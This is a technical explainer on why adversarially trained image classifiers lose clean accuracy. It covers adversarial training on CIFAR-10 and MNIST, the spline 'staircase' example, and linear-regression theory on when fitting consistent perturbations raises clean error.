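# When Limited Training Data Makes Robust Models Less Accurate

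## What does it mean for the accuracy cost of robustness to come only from limited data?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers fit it to a training set of labelled pictures and then test it on other pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could take a picture that a network labelled correctly, change it by an amount hardly anyone would notice, and get a wrong label. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples. To make them, they used a search procedure that looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on every network and every sample they studied. Random noise did much less harm, since handwritten digits so noisy that people could hardly read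 them still got the right label about half the time, while the adversarial versions never did.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst altered version of each training picture instead of the picture itself. It works in part, but the network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. One explanation is a shortage of training data. According to this explanation, a predictor that is both accurate and robust exists, the network could represent it, and adversarial training would find it given enough samples.

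### Clean error, robust error and adversarial training

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for a classifier and $P$ for the distribution that inputs and labels come from. The clean error of $f$ is the chance that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered input:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x) \neq y\big].$$

Clean accuracy is one minus this number. Many papers call the same quantity standard or natural error.

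Robust error needs a rule about what the adversary, whoever picks the alteration, may do. The rule takes the form of a perturbation set, which contains every allowed version of $x$:

$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single number in the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual 0-to-255 scale, every pixel value may move by up to eight steps, all of them at once if the adversary likes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, defined robust error as

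$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{there is an } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

When measuring robust error, a picture counts as a mistake if the classifier mislabels any version in its perturbation set. That set includes the unaltered picture, so robust error can never be lower than clean error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between the two boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed change can move across its decision boundary, the surface where its label switches.

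Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed version of the picture with the highest loss while the network stays fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst versions. In practice, an average over the training set replaces the expectation, and projected gradient descent approximates the attack. It repeatedly changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the result back into $B(x)$ if it has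 left.

Because the attack is approximate, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

### The CIFAR-10 observation

That network classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared the accuracies on test and training pictures, which raised the question of limited data.

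| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy, test pictures | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, training pictures | not reported | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, test pictures | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 42 points, but it also raised clean error, the error rate on ordinary pictures, from 4.8% to 12.7%. This 7.9-point difference is the clean gap, defined as the clean error of the adversarially trained model minus that of the normally trained model, with both trained on the same data.

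The loss of accuracy has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with normally trained baselines, matched by architecture. The robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8, 8.5 points on the larger photograph collection ImageNet at radius 4, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Under a milder adversary on CIFAR-10, the loss was 3.5 points. These figures only approximate the effect of robust training, since about half the baselines have a related architecture rather than the same one, and some of the robust models had extra training data. Still, only two robust models beat their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

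A model's test error is its training error plus its generalisation gap, the extra error it makes on pictures it was not trained on. In the 2019 table, both models had zero clean training error, so the whole 7.9-point difference in their test error came from the generalisation gap. If a network could not meet the harder objective, the failure would show up on the training set. Mądry and colleagues saw this with very small networks, which under adversarial training predicted the same class for every picture. The CIFAR-10 network, however, fitted every training picture and its attacked versions.

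Raghunathan and colleagues noted that poor generalisation can have two causes. The robust objective might need more samples, or the optimiser might settle on a bad solution for reasons unrelated to sample size, since a large network has many parameter settings with zero training error. These causes are hard to separate in experiments on neural networks, so they constructed problems with a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global one and the optimiser can be ruled out as the cause.

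### Three possible sources of the cost

An allowed perturbation may turn an input into one whose best label is different. No predictor can then give both inputs their best label and also keep its output the same under that perturbation. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed distributions where this happens in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), as did Zhang and colleagues.

Alternatively, an accurate and robust predictor exists, but the model class (the family of functions that the network can represent) is too small to contain it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives examples of this for linear classifiers.

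Or the predictor exists, the model class contains it, and the sample is too small for adversarial training to find it.

What separates a small sample from the other two is the behaviour of the clean gap as data accumulates. Let $\hat f^{\,\text{adv}}_n$ and $\hat f^{\,\text{std}}_n$ be the models that adversarial and normal training produce from the same $n$ samples, and let

$$G(n) = R_{\text{clean}}\big(\hat f^{\,\text{adv}}_n\big) - R_{\text{clean}}\big(\hat f^{\,\text{std}}_n\big).$$

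If limited data is the only reason robust models are less accurate, the trade-off is a finite-sample one: $G(n)$ is positive at some sample sizes but goes to zero as $n$ grows. If conflicting labels or an overly restrictive model class cause the loss of accuracy, $G(n)$ stays above zero however large $n$ becomes, and the trade-off is permanent.

The perfect training scores in the table do not show on their own that the accuracy cost comes only from limited data. They cannot rule out conflicting labels, because the 50,000 pictures lie so far apart in pixel space that a flexible network can fit the whole perturbation set around each one, even if the true labels change somewhere inside it. The scores are better evidence that the model class is not too small, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) adds that deep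 networks can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly. But a network that fits a finite set of pictures may still be unable to represent the right function everywhere, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

No experiment can fully test whether the gap in clean accuracy disappears with unlimited data, because every dataset is finite. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that the gap shrank as the subset grew, as a finite-sample trade-off predicts. Earlier curves from Tsipras and colleagues fit that prediction less well. Adversarial training helped clean accuracy when samples were few, most visibly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but began to hurt it as samples increased. (The 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues traced the MNIST loss to an adversarially trained model that had not converged.) Both sets of curves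 end at the size of the full dataset, so a gap that is still falling at 50,000 images might reach zero with more data, or it might level off at two percentage points.

### Consistent perturbations and the argument from human vision

Theory can go where the curves cannot, provided that it rules out conflicting labels by assumption. The assumption is that every allowed perturbation is consistent, meaning that it leaves the distribution of the correct label unchanged:

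$$P(y \mid x') = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

Someone who knew the true odds of each label would give the same odds for the altered input as for the original. Small rotations of a photograph or slight changes in its brightness probably meet this condition.

Consistency removes the conflict completely, and the proof, from the appendix of the 2019 paper, takes a few lines. Let $f^*$ be the predictor with the lowest possible clean error. It depends only on the label odds, and those are the same throughout $B(x)$, so $f^*$ gives one answer across the whole set. An attack on $f^*$ therefore achieves nothing, and its robust error equals its clean error. Any other predictor $f$ has a robust error at least as large as its own clean error, which in turn is at least as large as that of $f^*$. Hence

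$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\ge\; R_{\text{clean}}(f) \;\ge\; R_{\text{clean}}(f^*) \;=\; R_{\text{rob}}(f^*),$$

and $f^*$ is the best predictor on both counts. The same chain shows that any predictor with the lowest possible robust error must also have the lowest possible clean error. The reverse can fail. A predictor may be perfect on the inputs that nature supplies and hopeless on altered ones that almost never turn up by themselves. If the model class contains $f^*$ and training converges to the best member of the class, then whatever clean gap appears under consistent perturbations has to come from finite data.

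The usual evidence that real photographs fit this description comes from human vision. Researchers choose a radius so small that nobody can see the change, so a person who labels the original correctly will also label every altered version correctly. In 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that a classifier both accurate and robust exists by definition, namely the human one. Nakkiran had already used the same argument to reject the idea that robust classifiers do not exist. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the same premise when the subject began, calling their findings surprising because a tiny change to a picture does not normally alter what it shows.

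Tsipras and colleagues responded to the argument from human vision. People are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use faint patterns that people can't see. If so, human vision shows that a robust predictor can reach human accuracy, but leaves open whether one could keep the models' additional accuracy against an adversary. The answer depends largely on where the labels come from. If the correct label is defined as whatever people say when they look at the picture, an invisible change cannot alter it, so the perturbation is consistent. If the label instead records some fact about the object, an invisible pattern in the pixels may carry real information about that fact, and an adversary can erase that pattern. The argument from vision also requires the change to be invisible, which depends on the radius and the particular picture.

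A recent theorem limits the damage from conflicting labels without assuming consistency. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) considered two-class problems in which the classifier may be any region of the input space, so the model class is never too small. They compared the region that minimises robust error with the region that minimises clean error. Given unlimited data and label odds that pass through 50:50 at a definite rate, the two regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ where the clean boundary is smooth. Conflict therefore fades as the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks. It is harder to say how small it is at the radii people use, because in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10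 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful at radius 8.

### Two questions about sample size

"Robustness needs more data" can mean two things, and the literature often does not distinguish them. It can mean that reaching low robust error takes more samples than reaching low clean error. Schmidt and colleagues studied this claim, and Nakkiran used the same sense when listing sample size among the possible obstacles to robust classification. It can also mean that an adversarially trained model needs more samples than a normally trained one to reach the same clean error. Raghunathan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2019 and studied the second meaning.

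A claim about how many samples robust accuracy requires can apply to every learning algorithm, in which case no training method can avoid the requirement. The clean gap, by contrast, is a difference between two particular procedures trained on the same data, so a third procedure might close it without additional labels.

Clean error never exceeds robust error, so enough data to bring a model's robust error down to 5% also brings its clean error to 5% or below. But low clean error does not guarantee low robust error. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so it classified 41.5% of test pictures correctly until they were attacked. More data could reduce its clean error to the normal model's 4.8% and leave most of that 41.5% gap in place.

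## How can training on correctly labelled perturbations make a model less accurate?

Adversarial training with consistent perturbations adds true information to the training set, namely that the correct output stays the same throughout each perturbation set. True constraints usually help a statistical method because they rule out wrong functions. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a small regression problem, the staircase, in which this constraint raises clean error. Its inputs are single numbers, so the whole problem fits on one graph.

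### The staircase

The graph has one stair at each integer from 0 to $s-1$. An input comes from picking a stair $i$ at random and then, occasionally, stepping a little to one side of it:

$$x = \begin{cases} i & \text{with probability } 1-\delta,\\ i-\varepsilon & \text{with probability } \delta/2,\\ i+\varepsilon & \text{with probability } \delta/2.\end{cases}$$

The probability $\delta$ is close to zero, and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so rounding $x$ to the nearest integer always recovers its stair. With $\lfloor x\rceil$ for the rounded value, the outputs and perturbation sets are

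$$y = f^*(x) + \sigma v, \qquad f^*(x) = m\lfloor x\rceil, \qquad B(x) = \{\lfloor x\rceil-\varepsilon,\ \lfloor x\rceil,\ \lfloor x\rceil+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $v$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and the slope $m$ is 1 in the main case. The perturbations are consistent because the three points in a set share the same true value and noise distribution. On the integers alone, $f^*$ is a straight line. With the points beside them included, it is a staircase that is level across each set and rises to the next. The sets do not overlap, so each stair can have its own height, whereas in the example of Zhang and colleagues an invariant function has to be constant everywhere.

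Clean error here means the mean squared error on unaltered inputs. If we ignore noise, the staircase's clean and robust errors are both zero. The line $y = x$ is exact on the integers and misses the side points by $\varepsilon$, so its clean error is $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Its robust error is $\varepsilon^2$, because an adversary can always move the input to a side point. With $\delta = 0.01$, the line's robust error is a hundred times its clean error.

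The stairs are also not equally likely. Before normalisation, the first five have a weight of 0.2 each and all later ones have 0.01 each. On a staircase with ten stairs, the first five would together have about 95% of the probability, and each of the others just under 1%.

### Two ways to fit it

Raghunathan and colleagues fitted cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. They placed a joint between pieces at every position where an input can fall, so the family contains a curve that agrees with $f^*$ at all of them. Normal and adversarial training then give two estimators:

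$$\hat f_n^{\text{std}} = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\!\int\! f''(t)^2\,dt,$$

$$\hat f_n^{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\big(f(x')-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\!\int\! f''(t)^2\,dt.$$

The integral measures how much the curve bends, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for bending. A straight line incurs no penalty, while a staircase incurs one because it bends at every step.

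Both problems are convex. A spline's output is linear in its parameters, so each squared error is a convex function of them. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, and adding the curvature penalty preserves convexity. The optimiser therefore cannot be the cause of any difference between the two fitted curves. A weak attack cannot be the cause either, since the maximisation only compares three points.

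### From 40 samples to 25,000

With 40 samples, nearly every training point lies on an integer, and normal training finds a function close to the line. The line also predicts well on stairs missing from the sample, because they lie on it too.

Adversarial training has to fit each value at three positions, and a sloping line cannot take the same value at all three. The fitted curve therefore has a level step at each stair in the sample. Elsewhere the curvature penalty determines its shape, and the curve extrapolates badly.

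On a ten-stair version, 40 samples would miss any particular stair above the fifth about two times in three, and in roughly one training set in seven they would all fall on the first five stairs. If the robust curve then stayed at height 4 from the fifth stair onwards, its errors on the remaining stairs would range from 1 to 5. These errors would add about 0.52 to the mean squared error, even though those stairs have less than 5% of the total probability. The line's error $\delta\varepsilon^2$ is always below $\delta/4$.

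The staircase $f^*$ satisfies the constraint, but the constraint also rules out the line, which was wrong only at rare points. Many invariant curves remain, and the one with the smallest penalised loss matches $f^*$ poorly on stairs without data.

With 25,000 samples, the training set contains every stair, and even the rarest ones in the ten-stair version appear about 240 times. The robust estimator no longer has to extrapolate between or beyond stairs, and its curve comes close to $f^*$. It also gets side points right when they are missing from the sample, because the constraint supplies their values. Normal training learns about a side point only by sampling it, so its clean error is low but now higher than the robust estimator's. The clean gap therefore starts positive, shrinks as data accumulates and then becomes negative. With unlimited data, both estimators converge to $f^*$.

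Adversarial training achieved its purpose in these simulations, since its robust error was lower than that of normal training at every sample size. It also produced the more curved fit every time. The normally trained curve became more curved only as the sample grew large enough to reveal the steps.

The comparison depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. For each estimator and sample size, Raghunathan and colleagues searched a grid for the value with the lowest clean test error, so the result doesn't come from using one penalty that happened to suit normal training better. This is more generous than practice allows, since an engineer cannot tune on the test distribution. A heavy enough curvature penalty pushes any curve towards a straight line, so the size of the gap probably depends on how heavy the penalties in the grid were.

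Random data augmentation, which adds randomly chosen members of $B(x)$ to the training set, is less demanding than adversarial training but showed a similar loss of accuracy with small samples, so the effect does not depend on a worst-case search. The loss also appears without noise ($\sigma = 0$). The example does need a slope steep enough to make the true function complex and a $\delta$ small enough to keep the line's clean error low.

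### When the robust function is simple

If the slope $m$ is zero, every stair has the same height and $f^*$ is a horizontal line, which is robust and has no curvature. Here, adversarial training had lower clean error than normal training at every sample size, and the difference shrank with more data.

The benefit comes from cancelling noise. With few samples, normal training often fits a nearly straight line with the wrong slope, because the noise happened to tilt the data. Consider a line with slope $b$ that misses a training value by $r$ at the centre of its stair. The worst of the three positions gives a loss of

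$$\big(|r| + |b|\,\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

so adversarial training penalises slope as well as error. That helps when the true slope is zero. When the true slope is 1 and the outputs are noisy, the same term pulls the fitted line away from the truth. Without noise, adversarial training has nothing to cancel in the level case, and both methods find the level line from a single sample.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. They trained a small three-layer network on the full 60,000 digits and on subsets as small as one five-hundredth of that, with a perturbation radius of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network had lower clean error than the network with standard training, most clearly on small subsets, and both converged to the same small error as the sample grew. The adversarially trained network reached 91% robust accuracy with the full training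 set.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite at the same radius, with clean accuracy falling from 99.31% under normal training to 97.37% under adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed this drop to incomplete convergence and switched to Xavier initialisation, which sets the scale of the random starting weights from the sizes of the layers. Adversarial training then converged faster and reached the same robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. The change did not affect normal training.

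Other results from Tsipras and colleagues support this explanation. When they trained on half ordinary and half attacked digits, clean accuracy recovered to 99.17%, while robust accuracy fell only from 89.92% to 89.51%. Robustness therefore did not require most of the loss in clean accuracy. At the smaller radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained network reached 99.36% clean accuracy, slightly higher than the normally trained one.

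Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) still measured a fall in MNIST accuracy, from 98.98% to 97.78%, in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. They give the perturbation radius as 8/255, or about 0.03, but their normally trained network got every attacked digit wrong, while the one Tsipras and colleagues trained still got 29% right at the larger radius of 0.1. The 2025 experiment probably used a larger radius than stated, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

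### Invariance and complexity

The two slopes differ in how complex a function has to be to respect the invariance. In some of Nakkiran's constructed examples, where the model class is too small, a robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex than an accurate one. The staircase family does include the complex function, but accuracy falls because 40 samples are too few to determine it.

MNIST may be less like the level line than its error curves suggest. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), small networks classified MNIST digits accurately after normal training, but after adversarial training at radius 0.3 they predicted a single class, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks had. Classifying digits robustly therefore seems to need a larger network than ordinary classification does. The MNIST result shows that adversarial training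 can improve clean accuracy on real pictures, but it is weaker evidence that the improvement comes from the robust function being simple.

How complex a function is also depends on how you measure it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) argues that a robust decision boundary may look more complicated only because of how the data is represented, and may be no more complex by standard statistical measures. In the staircase example, someone who rounded every input before fitting would see a straight line, and 40 samples would be plenty. The staircase is complex only relative to a penalty on curvature in the original input, so the loss of accuracy comes from a mismatch between that penalty and the true function.

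Raghunathan and colleagues made the role of complexity precise in 2020 for linear models that fit their training data exactly. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter vector and $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ the shortest vector that fits the ordinary data. If also fitting the perturbations raises clean error by more than $c$, then

$$\|\theta^*\|_2^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2 > \gamma c,$$

where the positive constant $\gamma$ depends on the training inputs, the added points and the input distribution. A large cost therefore requires a truth that is considerably more complex, as measured by length, than what normal training finds. The converse does not follow, since a complex truth may cause no cost at all. The same paper has a general theorem on when the cost appears in linear regression.

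### The staircase as three fitted curves

The 2020 paper also contains a simpler version of the staircase with no noise in the outputs. The true function is $f^*(t) = \lfloor t\rfloor$, which rounds down, and each stair $i$ has one extra point at $i+\varepsilon$. Each estimator is the spline with the least curvature that passes through all its training points.

Suppose the true function is a staircase rising from left to right, with a few training points on its lower stairs. Normal training produces a straight line through the left edge of every step. The line cuts across the level parts but stays close to the staircase all the way up. A curve that also fits the perturbations follows the sampled steps closely, but it departs from the staircase on the upper stairs, where it has no data. Robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled inputs, produces a curve that rises with the line and levels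 off at every step.

A single correct point can cause the departure. Raghunathan and colleagues took ten stairs with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The spline through these is the line, and adding another integer leaves it unchanged. Adding a point halfway between two stairs can change the direction in which the curve extrapolates, with the largest damage near the edge of the data. Solving the spline equations shows how much:

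| Training points | Slope after the last point | Prediction at $t = 9$ (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, plus height 3 at 3.5 | 2.57 | 16.9 |
| The same, plus height 4 at 4.5 | −0.18 | 3.2 |

Whether the added point is at 3.5 or 4.5, its height is exactly right. With the point at 3.5, the curve has to stay level between 3 and 3.5 and then climb a full stair in half the usual distance, so it is too steep where the data ends. With the point at 4.5, the curve has to stop climbing just before the data ends, and it slopes slightly downwards at the end.

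The damage can grow without limit as the number of stairs $s$ increases. Raghunathan and colleagues considered an estimator that fits the whole level part of each sampled stair, with a number of samples proportional to $s$. The upper half of the stairs has a total probability proportional to $1/s$, and points off the integers are extremely rare. The chance that the sample misses the upper half therefore does not shrink to zero as $s$ grows. When that happens, the curve ends on a level step, and the continuation with the least curvature stays level while the true function keeps climbing. The estimator's expected clean error grows at least in proportion to $s$, while that of the normally trained curve falls towards zero, so the ratio between them grows at least as fast as $s^2$. The theorem keeps the number of samples per stair constant, so the gap can still disappear as data accumulates on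 a staircase of fixed size.

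## When exactly does fitting perturbations raise clean error in linear regression?

A cubic spline is a linear model because its output is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. Its curvature penalty is the squared length of the weights after a change of coordinates. The staircase is therefore a linear regression problem, and in 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues worked out when fitting perturbations raises clean error in linear regression generally. Their formula has two terms, and a problem with three parameters and one training point shows how both work.

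### Two fits to noiseless data

Suppose the output is an exact linear function of the input, $y = x^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector. The model is overparameterised: it has more parameters than training points, so many parameter vectors fit the data exactly. Let $S$ be the set of training pairs $(x, y)$, and let $A$ be a set of added pairs, each a perturbed training input with its correct output. The two estimators are

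$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}} = \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } x^\top\theta = y \text{ for every } (x,y) \in S,$$

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } x^\top\theta = y \text{ for every } (x,y) \in S \cup A.$$

Such estimators are called minimum-norm interpolators. The first is the normal fit and the second is the augmented fit. Clean error is again the mean squared error, which for a linear model is

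$$L(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

For inputs with mean zero, $\Sigma$ is the population covariance. It determines how much a parameter error in each direction raises clean error. An error in a direction where inputs hardly vary raises it by almost nothing.

This example adds specific numbers to one from Raghunathan and colleagues. The true parameter is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training point is $(0, 0, 1)$, with output 1. An adversary may add or subtract the vector $(1, 1, -1)$. The dot product of this vector and the true parameter is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the perturbation is consistent, meaning it never changes the correct output. Perturbing the training point gives $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1, 2)$, which also have output 1. The three input coordinates are uncorrelated. The first has variance 1, the second has variance 10,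 and the third can have any variance.

Fitting the training point requires the third weight to be 1. The normal fit sets the other two to zero because that gives the shortest weight vector. Fitting each perturbed point also requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the shortest vector that does this sets both to 1/2.

| | Normal fit | Augmented fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (0, 0, 1) | (½, ½, 1) |
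| Clean error, variances 1 and 10 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Robust error, variances 1 and 10 | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| Clean error, both variances 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The normal fit is wrong only in the first weight, by 1, so its clean error is $1 \times 1 = 1$. The augmented fit is wrong by ½ in each of the first two weights, so its clean error is $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 10 = 2.75$.

For the robust errors, assume the inputs are Gaussian. The adversary cannot move the augmented fit's output at all, so its robust error equals its clean error. It can move the normal fit's output by 1 in whichever direction is worse, which gives

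$$\mathbb{E}\big(|x_1|+1\big)^2 = 2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.60.$$

So fitting the perturbations lowers robust error but raises clean error, even though every output is correct and the true parameter has zero error of both kinds. This trade-off occurs only when the second variance is between 3 and about 13.4. Below 3, the augmented fit has lower error of both kinds. Above about 13.4, it has higher error of both kinds, so fitting perturbations with correct outputs does not always lower robust error.

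### The change in clean error

The parameter errors have a simple geometry. Split $\theta^*$ into the part that lies in the span of the training inputs (all their weighted sums) and the part perpendicular to it. Every exact fit agrees with $\theta^*$ inside the span. Outside it the data impose nothing, so the shortest fit is zero there. The error of the normal fit is therefore the perpendicular part of $\theta^*$, and the same argument applies to the augmented fit with its larger span. Up to sign,

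$$\theta^* - \hat\theta_{\text{std}} = \Pi^\perp_{\text{std}}\theta^*, \qquad \theta^* - \hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \Pi^\perp_{\text{aug}}\theta^*,$$

where $\Pi^\perp$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to the span.

Adding points can only enlarge the span, so the augmented fit's error is a piece of the normal fit's error. Call that remaining piece $w = \Pi^\perp_{\text{aug}}\theta^*$, and let $v = \Pi^\perp_{\text{std}}\Pi_{\text{aug}}\theta^*$ be the piece that the added points correct, with $\Pi_{\text{aug}}$ the projection onto the enlarged span. The normal fit's error is $v + w$, and the two pieces are perpendicular. In the example,

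$$(1, 0, 0) = \underbrace{(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)}_{v} + \underbrace{(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0)}_{w}.$$

By Pythagoras, the augmented fit can never be further from the truth than the normal fit in ordinary distance. Here the squared distance falls from 1 to ½. Clean error measures distance differently, because it weights each direction by $\Sigma$. It equals $(v+w)^\top\Sigma(v+w)$ for the normal fit and $w^\top\Sigma w$ for the augmented one. Subtracting gives Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper:

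$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The left side is how much clean error falls. The term $v^\top\Sigma v$, the benefit of correcting $v$, is never negative. The term $2w^\top\Sigma v$ can be negative, because two perpendicular vectors need not stay perpendicular once $\Sigma$ weights their coordinates. When it is negative, the errors $v$ and $w$ partly cancelled each other under normal training, and correcting only $v$ removes that cancellation and leaves the full error from $w$.

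In the example, $v$ and $w$ cancel in the second coordinate, where $v$ has ½ and $w$ has −½. The normal fit gets the second weight exactly right because the shortest vector puts a zero there and the true weight happens to be zero. Fitting the perturbations makes this weight wrong, and inputs vary most in this direction. The benefit is 2.75 and the cross term is −4.5, so clean error rises by 1.75.

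Consistency does little to keep perturbations away from the harmful directions, because it only requires the perturbation to have zero product with $\theta^*$, which is a single equation. In the example, an adversary could change the first two coordinates in any way and then adjust the third to keep the output the same. Raghunathan and colleagues show that consistency still allows harmful perturbations whenever the normal fit has some error.

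### When added points are safe

Corollary 1 of the paper gives three conditions, any one of which ensures that the augmented fit's clean error is no higher than the normal fit's.

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix or a multiple of it, a parameter error of a given size adds the same amount to clean error in every direction, and the cross term is zero because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular. The equal-variance row of the table shows this case, where clean error falls from 1 to 0.5.

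If the training and added points together span the whole space, $w$ is zero and the augmented fit is exactly $\theta^*$. In the example, this would happen if the adversary could also add $(0, 1, 0)$. The second weight would then have to be 0, so the first would be 1.

The remaining condition concerns a single added point. It is safe if the part of it outside the training span is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a direction that $\Sigma$ stretches without turning. Then $\Sigma v$ is parallel to $v$ and perpendicular to $w$. The main text of the paper asks instead for the added point itself to be an eigenvector, which is not enough. Keep the same true parameter and training point, but let the inputs have covariance

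$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 10 & -8\\ 1 & -8 & 9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and its correct output is 1, the same as the training point's. Adding it still produces the fit $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$ and still raises clean error from 1 to 2.75. The paper's appendix has the correct version.

The appendix also shows that no added point can raise clean error if the normal fit's error is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, as it is in the worked example, and the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most twice the smallest. With variances of 1 and 10, and considering only the first two coordinates, a single added point does no harm if its direction is within about 19 degrees of the first axis or exactly along the second. The point $(1, 1, 0)$, at 45 degrees, is close to the worst choice, since no single point could raise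 clean error by more than 1.78.

### Complexity, and two truths that fit the same data

The link between a large cost and a complex truth, which is Proposition 1 of the paper, has a short proof that also gives a value for the constant $\gamma$. The gap in squared length, $\|\theta^*\|_2^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2$, equals $\|v\|_2^2 + \|w\|_2^2$. The augmented fit's clean error $w^\top\Sigma w$ is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|_2^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. So if clean error rises by more than $c$,

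$$\|\theta^*\|_2^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2 \;>\; \frac{c}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

In the example, the gap in squared length is $2 - 1 = 1$. If the third variance is at most 10, the bound allows error to increase by up to 10, and the actual increase is 1.75. The bound is loose, but it rules out a large increase when the normal fit is nearly as long as the true parameter vector.

Fitting the same perturbations can lower clean error if the true parameter is different, even if its norm is the same. If it is $(0, 1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0, 1)$, the perturbation is still consistent, and the training point and both perturbed points still have output 1, so both fits are unchanged. But the normal fit now has a clean error of 10, because it misses the weight on the high-variance direction. The augmented fit still has a clean error of 2.75, which is 7.25 lower.

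In general, reversing the sign of $w$ gives another possible true parameter that has the same length and fits all the same data, but reverses the sign of the cross term. So every case in which the added points hurt has a counterpart in which they help, and we cannot tell from the labelled data which of the two is real. If both were equally likely, adding the points would lower the clean error by $v^\top\Sigma v$ on average.

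The theorem doesn't establish which kind is more common in practice. There is some reason to worry about the harmful kind, because in the example it occurs where the normal fit already predicts well, with an error of 1 instead of 10, which leaves less room for improvement and more for harm. Image classifiers with 95% clean accuracy look more like that case, but this is an analogy. Testing it would require measuring the cross term on real data, where $\theta^*$ is unknown.

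### The norm that the fit minimises

A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to select some functions over others when many fit the data. Here the bias is toward a small $\|\theta\|_2$, which weights all directions equally, while the test error weights them by $\Sigma$. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the increase in clean error to this mismatch.

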